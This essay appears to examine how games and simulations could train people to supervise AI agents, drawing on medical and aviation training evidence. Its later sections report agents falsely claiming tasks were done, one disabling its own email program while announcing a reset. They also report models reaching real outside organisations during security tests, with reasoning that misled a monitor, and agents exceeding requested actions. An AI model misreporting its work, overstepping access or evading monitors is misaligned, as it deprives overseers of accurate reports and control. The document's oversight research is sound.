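The best reply to the case against training is that engineered safeguards also depend on people to choose them, set them up and leave them on. Grigorev, for example, had turned off approval prompts before his accident. CDC itself recommends training workers and supervisors to use the controls an employer has chosen.

Users often switch safeguards off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks off, and that 62% of users have at some point skipped the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Some users switch off a safeguard because it interferes with their work. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that limit which files an agent's commands can reach but also block legitimate work such as running tests. The agent then keeps asking to run commands outside the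 sandbox, until some users disable the sandbox entirely. The CDC advises that a good engineering control shouldn't get in the way of the job.

A game could let players practise this choice. It might give them ten hours to prepare before an ordinary month of work, with four needed for separate accounts, two for a nightly restore test and one for deletion protection. Some safeguards would slow every later task a little. In many games nothing would go wrong, and the player who had prepared least would finish first.

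Choosing safeguards may be easier to teach than vigilance because people do it rarely and can take their time. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of the rejected plans were probably just bad, but the difference suggests people think harder about larger decisions.

There is also evidence against this hope. Wu and colleagues found that developers who worried more about the risks of agents were no more likely to use safeguards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants wrote blocked fewer of the agent's excesses than requiring approval for each action did. So a game would have to persuade people to want safeguards and teach them which ones work.

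A game could reduce losses without persuading every team to turn on deletion protection. In the illustrative calculation, this protection cuts losses from 50 to 2.5. If a game led one team in five to turn it on, average losses would fall to 40.5 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 2.5), about the same as if training had made every reviewer more alert.

A large company doesn't have to persuade each employee, because one administrator can set the default for everybody. The game is worth an hour of that administrator's time, and perhaps their manager's. It could matter more to people who work alone, because they presumably choose their own settings. About a third of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they were freelancers or independents.

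## How much realism a lesson needs to carry over

An administrator who learns about safeguards from a text game will later have to use a real settings page, which looks nothing like the game. People who favour realistic simulations expect that much of the lesson will not carry over. They argue that if the exercise looks and behaves like the job, trainees can respond as they would at work and don't have to keep imagining what is missing. Pico (2026) sets out this argument and then questions it in *From Realism to Learner Engagement*.

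Defenders of simple simulations expect them to work about as well as realistic ones, and perhaps better for beginners, because alarms and flashing monitors take up attention that a beginner needs for the task. Simple simulations are also cheaper, so people can practise more often.

If realism matters for transfer, people who practised on a crude simulation should do well in the classroom but then fall behind at work, compared with people who practised on a realistic one. Medicine has the largest body of direct comparisons between the two, though none of them involves AI agents.

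### Cheap and costly simulators

A medical school can teach resuscitation on a plain rubber model or on a computerised manikin that has a pulse, changes colour and responds to treatment. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, point out that most studies of expensive simulators compare them with no training at all. A school can't learn from such a study whether a cheap model would have worked as well.

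Twenty-four studies compared costly simulators with cheaper ones for teaching trainees to listen to hearts and lungs, use surgical techniques, or manage emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Both kinds were better than nothing, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the costly kind. A small study can easily miss a real advantage, so these results prove little by themselves. The average differences, which were only 1–2%, are harder to explain away.

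Three later reviews seem at first to support realism more: Kim, Park and Shin (2016), *Effectiveness of simulation-based nursing education depending on fidelity*; Huang, Tang and colleagues (2019), *Educational efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in neonatal resuscitation training*; and Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook (2023), *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals*. Their results are effect sizes.

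| Review | Trainees | Comparison | Result | How the studies tested people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nurses and nursing students | Each simulator with a control group | Realistic 0.86, medium 1.03, simple 0.35 | Knowledge, skill and attitudes |
| Huang and colleagues | People learning to resuscitate newborns | Realistic with simple | Skill 0.64, knowledge 0.39 | Written tests and simulators, straight after training |
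| Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook | Doctors, nurses and students | Realistic with traditional teaching | 0.80 overall | Outside the simulator, straight after training |

In the nursing figures, the benefit was more than twice as large with realistic simulators as with simple ones, but realism may not explain the whole gap. The three studies that used only simple simulators trained working nurses, while most studies of realistic ones trained students, who probably had more to learn. Kim and colleagues also suspect that teachers often leave out debriefing, the guided discussion after an exercise, when the equipment is simple, so some of the gap may be due to the discussion. Medium-fidelity manikins produced the largest benefit, though only two studies tested them.

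The newborn trials are a fairer test, because researchers randomly assigned similar trainees to one simulator or the other. They favour the realistic manikins, but the figure for skill rests on three trials, and the true advantage could plausibly range from 0.06, which is almost nothing, to 1.21, which is very large. Researchers retested students after three months in only one of the trials comparing the two kinds of manikin, and by then the groups no longer differed.

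Only one of the 15 studies in the newborn review also tested trainees in real life. In that study, Finan and colleagues trained 13 junior doctors on a realistic manikin, and the doctors' scores improved in the simulator but not in the clinic. Thirteen people are too few to settle much, and the study had no group trained on a simple model, which might have done no better. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any score measured on the same simulator people trained on.

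Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook avoided that problem by including only studies that tested people somewhere other than the simulator they trained in. The effect was 0.55 for written knowledge and 1.16 when experts judged the results of work on patients, cadavers or animal models. So what people learn in a simulator can carry over, at least for a short time. But the review left out simple simulators, so it can't show that realism was the reason. Its largest effect for any type of simulation was 1.28, for computerised patient cases, which are the closest thing in the review to a browser game. That figure is tentative because it comes from only seven results in weaker studies.

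*Simulation instructional design features with differences in clinical outcomes* (Low, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about the workplace. It includes only studies that measured what trainees did on the job or what happened to patients. Eleven of these compared types of simulator, and most found no difference. In one, 110 medical students learned to deliver babies on either an expensive high-tech manikin or a cheap simulator that a person wears. Supervisors later rated the two groups' deliveries about the same.

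These studies are mostly small, and they can't rule out a modest benefit from greater realism. But if crude simulators regularly left people unprepared for real patients, these studies should have shown it.

### Matching the task instead of the look

The label "realistic" may predict so little because it covers two different things. In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (2014), Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues proposed replacing "fidelity" with two terms, "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment". They want designers to concentrate on the second, which is much the same as task fidelity, meaning that the exercise demands the same operations as the job.

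Doctors use ultrasound to guide a needle into a blood vessel, and they can practise on a chicken breast from a supermarket. The chicken breast looks nothing like a patient, but Lamé and Dixon-Woods (2020), in *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*, explain that it reproduces the effect of ultrasound better than high-tech manikins do, so the trainee can perform the right actions and see the right picture.

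One of the exceptions that Low and colleagues found fits this idea. Medical students in Thailand learned to give injections, some on a manikin only and some on a manikin and then on each other. When they later injected children, the second group was better at preparing the child and giving the injection, but no better at checking the order, choosing the site or handling the syringe. Students can practise reassuring a classmate but not a manikin, while either works equally well for learning where to inject.

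In another exception, beginners learned how to behave in surgery better in a mock operating room than in an online one. Presumably they needed to practise where to stand and what not to touch, which is hard to do with a mouse.

This idea can become circular, because whenever a crude simulator works, its defenders can say that it must have matched the task. It is useful only if the designer lists the operations the job requires before building anything, and then checks whether the exercise requires them too.

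The first column below shows what the list might look like for someone who has to read an agent's plan before approving it. The two games are invented.

| What the job demands | A text-only game | A polished terminal game |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing roughly what the plan should contain | A short brief lets the player work out that the task needs five or six changes | The player sees the plan with no background |
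| Reading a long and mostly dull list | 100 plain lines | Eight lines, with the dangerous one in red |
| Deciding when nothing is obviously wrong | Most plans are harmless | Every plan hides a fault |
| Paying for a refusal | Refusing a good plan costs an hour | Refusing always earns points |

Players of the terminal game practise looking for red text, but a real plan may not mark the dangerous line at all. In the plainer-looking text game, players practise the comparison that Alexey Grigorev made too late, when he saw about a hundred new resources instead of the handful he expected.

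The game doesn't match the job completely, because it has to tell the player how big the plan should be, whereas Grigorev knew this from experience. A developer who joined the project last week wouldn't know it, and practicing on a fictional website wouldn't teach them. A company could fix this by using plans from its own projects in the game, which would cost very little.

### Realistic surroundings and false confidence

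A designer can also make the surroundings more realistic without changing the task. Yee, Bambach and colleagues (2025) did this in *When teaching procedures in simulation, do simulation adjuncts translate to better performance?*, with 50 junior doctors learning to place a balloon that stops severe bleeding in the gullet. Half began with a 15-minute case in a mock emergency room, with alarms, a heart monitor and a towel covered in fake blood. Both halves had 45 minutes of teaching and practice on the same model, which sat on a classroom table for the other half.

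The alarms and blood didn't help. About a month later both groups had improved, and after about five months the classroom group was slightly ahead, although it had trained for less time. The researchers call the difference modest and doubt it would matter to patients.

The tests also took place in a plain simulation classroom, which suited the group that had trained in one. Supporters of realistic surroundings would say that practising with alarms helps when alarms are going off, and this experiment didn't test that. So it is evidence against using fake blood to teach the steps of a procedure, but it doesn't show whether fake blood helps people stay calm in an emergency.

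Realism can also make people think they have learned more than they have. In *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence*, Massoth, Röder and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 135 medical students to learn resuscitation on either a highly realistic manikin or a basic one. Average scores on a 20-question test rose by 4.5 points in both groups, from 12 to 16.5 with the realistic manikin and from 11.5 to 16 with the basic one.

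In a simulated cardiac arrest, the basic group did slightly better. 42% of them kept up chest compressions while preparing the defibrillator, compared with 21% of the realistic group. Four of about 25 measures clearly favoured the basic group, while chance alone would produce about one clear difference. The people scoring the videos knew which group was which, so the safest reading is that realism brought no advantage.

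Yet 41% of the realistic group believed they handled a resuscitation better than the other group, whose performance they had never seen. Some of this confidence probably came from the equipment itself. Before the course started, 69% of the realistic group expected to learn more because of the manikin they had been given, and 53% still thought so at the end.

The participants were students, and experienced staff may judge their own abilities more accurately. If the effect does apply to AI agents, it could be harmful. An engineer who has handled a dozen simulated incidents in a visually impressive 3D control room may feel ready to give an agent access to production, and a manager who has seen the control room may agree. A plain text game is less likely to give either of them that confidence. This is a reason to test what people can do after training and to ignore how ready they feel.

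### Training in the real workplace

The most realistic place to train is the workplace itself. Hospitals do this through in situ simulation, in which staff treat a manikin in their own ward, with their own equipment and colleagues. For *Authentic roles matter*, Krarup, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 doctors and nurses who had trained this way in a Danish intensive care unit. Thirteen of the 16 thought the lessons carried over to their work better than those from training elsewhere.

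These findings are staff perceptions, and nobody measured whether the staff treated patients any better afterwards. Krarup, who conducted the interviews, was also a senior doctor in the department and led the training programme, so colleagues may have been reluctant to criticise it to him. Krarup and colleagues also cite a study by Sørensen and colleagues in which maternity staff cared less about where they trained.

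The reasons people gave are still useful. A junior doctor said that in a familiar room, part of the brain no longer had to picture the surroundings. Others said that an unfamiliar room gives people an excuse for their mistakes. Some found the rest of the exercise spoiled after they were told they had inserted a cannula when they hadn't. Most preferred to play their own role, and those given another profession sometimes played it for laughs. A company running a drill about an agent should probably let its communications manager play that role in the drill.

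The exercises also led to changes that don't depend on how much participants thought they had learned. Staff found that an emergency kit for opening the airway was too hard to unwrap, so the department changed the equipment. After a simulated allergic reaction, it began assigning an anaesthetist to the operating room every day in case of an emergency. Low and colleagues describe another study by Sørensen in which training on site also gave the organisation more information for practical changes. So there is a stronger case for using the real workplace to fix problems there than to teach staff.

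In a study by Mduma and colleagues, also in that review, brief and frequent practice on site was associated with fewer infant deaths than a single-day course. Staff practised for three minutes a week and 40 minutes a month. But the practice differed from the course in frequency as well as location, and frequency may well have mattered more than location.

### Which details to copy

The comparisons suggest that realism improves skills more than knowledge. In the newborn trials, the advantage of realistic manikins was larger for skill (0.64) than for knowledge (0.39). In the nursing review, the result for physical skills was 1.03 with realistic simulators and 0.38 with simple ones, but the results for knowledge were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.47. The 0.47 comes from a single result, so the pattern is worth taking seriously but too uncertain to rely on.

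Examples from medicine and shipping suggest that the realism needed depends on the task. Lamé and Dixon-Woods report that lifelike manikins are better than doll-like ones for training in obstetric emergencies, which demand a lot of technical skill. Short videos were enough for a study of how family doctors decide whether to investigate a possible lung cancer. Kim, Sharma and colleagues (2021) write in *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* that desktop simulators suit beginners and fairly simple mental tasks, while a full replica of a ship's bridge is more useful for complex tasks and teamwork.

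Training in procedures for managing AI agents needs to be realistic when the details are what people have to learn. Someone who may have to revoke an agent's credentials at night should practise on the real screen, because much of the difficulty is in finding it, logging in and understanding the error message, which a cartoon button labelled "revoke" doesn't teach.

Cues need to be realistic too. A player who has learned that agents sometimes falsely report success still has to spot a false report in a log, among hundreds of lines that look fine. Timing can also be a cue. Pico warns that if a test result arrives in two minutes instead of the usual 20, trainees may make decisions that would be wrong in a real hospital. A game in which every backup finishes instantly may mislead players in the same way.

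Concepts need much less realism. The table of two competing laboratories shows why each one rushes, and a photorealistic office would add nothing. The same goes for the idea that a backup is useless if whoever deletes the database can delete the backup too. Nobody has shown that players apply such ideas at work, but there is little reason to think better graphics would help.

The realism that matters most for supervising agents is often easy to provide. A team could borrow Julia Evans's method and paste real plans and logs from its own agents, including the boring lines, into a text-only game. This would give people practice reading the kind of plans and logs they will have to read when supervising agents, though it wouldn't prepare them for the shock of an unexpected fault, which even trained pilots find difficult.

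## What surprise, time pressure and ambiguous signals change

Airline pilots practise emergencies throughout their careers, but they usually know which one is coming and when. In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published an experiment on how well pilots handle emergencies without that warning. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, whom Aviation Week's *NASA Tackles Memorized Pilot Training* describes as seasoned captains and first officers.

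The experiment used three emergencies from regular training. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists them as a stall (the wings lose lift), wind shear near the ground (the wind changes suddenly) and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the form they knew from training and in a less predictable one.

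All 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency in its familiar form, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). In the unfamiliar form, they frequently struggled or made critical errors. They also took longer to respond, and their responses varied much more from pilot to pilot.

The pilots knew what to do, since they did it whenever the emergency looked as it had in training. Geven's explanation is that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which ordinary drills don't teach. But the experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from surprise, because the emergencies were unfamiliar in form as well as unexpected.

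In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), 20 pilots recovered from one stall they expected and one they didn't. About a quarter failed to follow the standard procedure when surprised, though they recovered without losing much height. The experimenter had distracted them just beforehand, for instance by asking them to rate how sick they felt, so distraction may explain part of the result.

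Although none of these pilots was supervising an AI agent, a developer who picks "revoke the credentials" in a quiz about runaway agents has shown roughly what the 747 pilots showed in the familiar version.

### Startle and surprise

Diarra and colleagues distinguish startle from surprise, which people often confuse. Startle is a reflex caused by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. It disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expects and what they perceive. It can build slowly, and the absence of an expected event can cause it.

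In the incidents that American pilots and other aviation staff reported to a national database between 1994 and 2013, surprise came up 902 times and startle 134 times. People who supervise software are probably startled even less often, except perhaps when an alert wakes them at night. They can still be surprised often, because an agent can silently do something unexpected.

### Practice that varies

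In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light propeller plane that most of them hardly knew. They practised handling an engine failure or a faulty rudder for about half an hour, then took a surprise test.

| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots knew beforehand | Which fault to expect and how to respond | At first, only that something would fail |
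| Order | All the runs with one fault, then the next fault | Faults alternated |
| Conditions | Much the same each time | Timing, wind and the side affected changed |
| Landed on the runway in the surprise test | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the test, one engine gradually lost power and then the rudder lost most of its effect. Both groups had practised the principle that unequal engine power turns the plane and the controls can't correct this at low speed, but nobody had practised applying it to a landing. Four of the pilots whose practice had been predictable lost control completely.

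The varied group did no better when faced with a surprise unrelated to the practised faults, a false speed reading. Varied practice seems to have taught them the principle, but there is no sign that it made them better at coping with surprise in general.

The varied group also took longer to identify faults during practice, so an instructor who judged the methods by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the worse one. The experiment had only ten pilots in each group and tested them in the same simulator soon after practice, so it can't show how large the benefit is or how long it lasts.

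A game about agents could vary its scenarios in the same way. To teach that an agent's report doesn't prove the work was done, the game might have the agent claim to have made a backup in one round, sent a refund in another, and deleted a file in a third. Rounds about other faults would come in between, so that players couldn't assume the last answer would work again.

Some training aims at surprise in general. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, gave half of 40 airline crews a briefing and some practice on startling events, then tested all 40 on emergencies they had not been told about. The trained crews flew significantly better. The briefing also covered the right pitch and power settings for an unusual event, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing the settings rather than staying calm.

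The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM worked on a simple technique for pilots to use after a surprise. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* reports that forty pilots who learned it became better at collecting information after an unexpected event, but would need more repetition for the effect to last. A classroom session was more effective when combined with coaching in the simulator.

Engineers can often stop the agent and think, which gives them an advantage over pilots. Stopping isn't always safe, since an agent interrupted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. But a team could decide in advance which tasks anyone may interrupt without asking, so a surprised engineer would have one less thing to work out.

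### Starting the emergency yourself

In a browser game, the player usually clicks to begin an incident and clicks again when ready to continue. In some flight simulator exercises, trainees also start the event themselves, by slowing the plane until it stalls. Some instructors worry that flying on through the alarms that sound before the stall teaches pilots to ignore them.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues compared two ways of training airline pilots to recover from stalls, with 20 pilots in each group. One group flew into each stall themselves. The other group started with the simulator paused, and the alarm sounded as soon as the instructor restarted it. Afterwards, all 40 pilots had to recover from a stall caused by a sudden gust while they were looking away from the main display.

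| | Started the stalls themselves | Responded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Felt time pressure before training, in an announced stall (0–100) | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| Felt time pressure after training, in a surprise stall | 66.3 | 52.8 |
| Reaction time in the surprise stall | 2.36 seconds | 2.49 seconds |
| Typical score for telling stalls from other events | 6 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 |

The pilots who had started their own stalls felt much more rushed when a stall happened unannounced. *Negative transfer of training*, a fuller report on the same experiment, suggests that too great a contrast between self-paced practice and real events could be hazardous.

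Yet these pilots reacted no more slowly than the others. They may also have been better at recognising a stall, perhaps because they had watched the warning signs develop. Four pilots in the other group, but none in the self-started group, mistook the shaking of a plane at high speed for a stall. The difference in overall scores was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072).

Landman and colleagues call the study exploratory because they compared many measures without correcting for the added chance of a false positive. They recommend using both methods, which seems sensible for games about agents too. A player could first watch a failure develop at their own pace to learn its signs, and later face one that starts without the player clicking anything.

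### What a menu gives away

Even an unannounced failure becomes obvious when the game stops and offers three choices. The menu shows the player that a decision is due and lists the options, and it usually stops the clock.

Gary Klein's research on experienced decision-makers suggests that this removes much of the difficulty. In the 1980s, he began studying how fire commanders make decisions with little time, and found that they mostly don't compare options. A commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind what to watch for, what should happen next and what to do. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action and looks for a different one only if it seems likely to fail.

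In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and the floor soon collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. A game menu that listed "leave the building" would have given him both the idea and the cue to consider it at that moment.

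The same thing can happen with an agent's log. In this invented example, an agent is moving old invoices to an archive:

```
14:02  412 invoices copied, archive checked, originals deleted
14:03  398 invoices copied, originals deleted
14:04  405 invoices copied, originals deleted
14:05  391 invoices copied, originals deleted
```

The agent checked the archive only once. If a later copy failed, the company has lost those invoices, and the only clue is two missing words.

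Suppose the game pauses at 14:03 and the player must choose whether to continue, check the archive or stop the agent. A player who has not read the log has a two-in-three chance of guessing a safe answer. The agent also deletes no invoices during the pause. In a live system, it would delete about 1,200 more originals while a supervisor took three minutes to decide.

A game with menus is a fair imitation of approving an agent's commands one at a time, because an approval prompt is a menu and the agent normally waits for the answer. But supervising an agent that works without asking is probably becoming the more common task, and menus imitate that poorly.

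Menus can also help beginners, who may not know that they can revoke an agent's credentials until a menu lists the option. The commanders Klein studied had years of experience with fires. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later agreed that such intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to learn and people get enough feedback. Someone who has seen only two agent failures has few patterns to recognise, and the next model may fail differently.

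In a small study reported by Werfelman (2023), airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable speed readings. Experience might explain some of the difference, since test pilots spend more of their time dealing with odd behaviour in planes, but airlines and manufacturers may also select different kinds of people.

Checklists have a similar limitation to menus, because an "if this happens, do that" instruction helps only once somebody has recognised what is happening. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) adds that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover them all. The same is presumably true of an agent that can run any command.

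### When the report and the system disagree

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, files and command lines. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that in several cases an agent said it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted this. Some information that agents claimed to have deleted was still accessible.

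In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the related email. The agent had no tool for deleting email. It eventually proposed resetting the whole account, asked her to confirm, and announced that the reset was complete. In fact, it had disabled its own email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone.

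An owner who checked would have found a message reporting success and an email program that no longer worked, both of which would fit a successful deletion. To find out whether the email still existed, the owner would probably have had to open the mailbox another way.

Silence was also ambiguous, because an owner who heard nothing couldn't tell whether all was well or a scheduled task had never started. Every half hour, the software prompted each agent to check whether anything needed attention, and it hid the agent's reply if nothing did. Until a software update on 10 February, scheduled tasks often failed to run.

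Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that such failures can happen. They ignored some of the software's security recommendations and gave the agents unusually wide access. The cases are therefore more useful as material for scenarios than as a guide to how often to expect such failures. A text game could reproduce the email case by displaying the agent's message and showing the mailbox only to players who ask for it.

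### Exercises that reached real systems

The people running an exercise can be wrong about whether it is only an exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test had a fictional setting, and the instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

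*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic in July, reports that neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the tests knew this. The two affected organisations that the company had reached hadn't noticed anything either. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the records.

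The operators could have discovered the problem by checking every possible route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs during them, or reviewing the network records more thoroughly afterwards. Reading everything would have been impractical, since the July review covered 141,006 runs and each run involved in the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

The logs were also hard to interpret. Test designers often include realistic details, so a reader could reasonably assume that an apparently real company was part of the scenario. The models also repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

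By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless, and that its own claims about what the models believed had been too strong. One model's reasoning also misled an automated monitor that the company later ran on the records. The monitor would have missed the incident that concerned the company most.

A pilot who hears that an exercise is starting expects something to go wrong, but staff who believe they are running an exercise may relax because they think it can't harm anything outside it. The word "simulation" in the instructions was weak evidence of isolation, just as an agent's report of success is weak evidence that it succeeded. A team planning a drill with agents should test the isolation directly, for example by checking that the test machine cannot open an ordinary website.

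### What a cheap game can add

A designer can add several of these conditions to a text game without better graphics:

| Condition | A cheap way to add it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced onset | Begin with routine work and don't reveal whether anything will fail | The player knows it is a game |
| Time pressure | Let the agent keep working while the player reads | No customer or manager is waiting |
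| False alarms | Include strange-looking events with harmless explanations | A needless stop costs only points |
| Quiet rounds | Let most rounds end without a fault | Real faults are much rarer |

An unannounced start seems to add some pressure, at least in a flight simulator. PsyPost describes an experiment in which pilots' heart rates rose more after an unexpected engine failure than after an expected one. But people who have come to be tested are hard to surprise. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* included extra surprising scenarios because of expected difficulty in surprising enough of the pilots.

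False alarms and quiet rounds work only if the scoring makes players choose carefully. Suppose a game has faults in three of its 20 rounds, and players lose 20 points for missing a fault and 4 for stopping the agent needlessly. A player who never stops the agent loses 60 points, and one who always stops it loses 68. A player who catches two faults and makes two needless stops loses only 28.

Faults are still far too common in a game where 17 of 20 rounds are quiet. Zhang found severe misreporting in about one session in 50. At that rate, a game with five-minute rounds would take more than four hours to show the average player one case, and few people would play that long.

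A short game can't reproduce tiredness, other urgent work or the fear of having destroyed something that belongs to someone else. A company can come closer to real conditions by placing a harmless test in ordinary work, as Anthropic did when it showed paid testers a dangerous command that wouldn't run. The person being tested then has a task to finish and no particular reason to expect a fault.

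## Whether meeting failures in a game changes how people supervise AI agents

Someone who has used a coding agent daily for a month without trouble has good reason to trust it, and will probably check its work less in the second month. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Games about AI failures are partly meant to prevent this by letting people see an agent fail before one fails at work.

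Complacency can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when nobody notices that an agent has stopped making backups. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as Alexey Grigorev did when he let his agent run `terraform destroy`.

### Training with an aid that fails

The closest experiments on training come from Berlin and predate AI agents. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels and gas flows, but they had to click for each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

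The students spent four hours learning to find faults by hand, then came back on another day to train with the aid. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the others.

All of them then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

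| | Warned only | Warned, and saw two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

A warning was not enough for most students. But the warned group seems to have learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had learned from the training, since the two groups did almost equally well on the second failure. If so, the training let people have their first failure where it did no harm. That could matter a lot with an AI agent, whose first serious failure may delete a database.

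The training did not make students more likely to catch the aid's wrong diagnosis. Students who caught it had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who followed it had checked only 49%. Yet a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong before accepting it. They either did not understand the readings or did not trust them over the aid.

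These results come from 23 students, so the 80% and 18% probably represent eight students and two students. The students also took the test soon after the training, on the same simulator.

### Which failure people practised

In an earlier Berlin experiment summarised by Bahner and colleagues, the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Seeing these errors reduced trainees' complacency but did not eliminate it. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that the aid could fail, but checked no more than the others while the aid was silent. People who later followed wrong advice tended to have checked little, though not everyone who checked little made that error.

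Other researchers later trained 45 people for three and a half hours and tested them a week later. In training, the aid worked perfectly for some people, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a false diagnosis. The groups started with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared as the test went on.

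People seem to learn which part of a machine is unreliable and continue to trust the rest. This is sensible, because an aid that misses some faults may still diagnose the others well. But it is a problem for game designers, because a player who has seen an agent falsely report a backup may be no quicker to question a plan that deletes too much. People did not apply the lesson from one function to another on the same simulator, and players of a browser game would have to apply it to a different agent on a different screen.

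More encouragingly, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people more strongly than correct advice does. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported similar results from two follow-up experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. A short game with one memorable failure might therefore offset the effect of a fair amount of uneventful use.

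Manzey also co-wrote a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which is much less encouraging. It concludes that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people's tendency to make omission and commission errors with an imperfect aid.

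The review and the experiments are compatible if training reduces these errors without eliminating them. Two students in the trained group still overlooked the first missed fault. According to the review, complacency is likely when several tasks compete for attention, as they do for an engineer who runs four agents at once while answering messages.

### People working with today's AI

Recent studies show that the problem persists with AI models, but they provide less evidence on whether training helps. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. Its suggestions made people considerably more accurate when it was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who saw its answers adopted the incorrect ones more often than not.

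*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people simulated tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to complete with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. When participants saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong.

Before the tasks, 193 of the participants said they had already had a bad experience with AI. On a five-point scale, they trusted AI less than the others did (3.65 against 4.30) and reported checking more (4.31 against 3.82). They were almost as confident that they could spot a problem (3.96 against 4.11). Bad experiences may make people more careful, or people who check more may find more failures. In the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, those who knew of an incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely.

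Afterwards, more than 90% of the participants who perceived the risk said they would be more cautious. This is the study's most encouraging result for training, but it deserves little weight because people said it just after taking part, and the researchers did not observe how they used agents later. Participants' answers before the tasks had been a poor guide to what they did. About three-quarters had said that they often checked AI output. Participants rated a medical task as the most serious of the nine but noticed its problem only 7.3% of the time.

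Frequent failures don't seem to be enough either. In the permissions experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group began by writing policies, with rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the agent to ask them each time. They then approved most of these requests, including 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

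Yan did not test training, but the result suggests that people can encounter repeated failures and learn nothing if they aren't told which actions were failures, and a game can at least provide that feedback.

None of these recent studies compared people who had practised with a failing agent to people who had not. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must measure both whether people catch an AI's errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A study making this comparison would need both measures, because a game could teach players to distrust and reject everything, which takes much less skill than checking the output.

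### A failure in one session in a hundred

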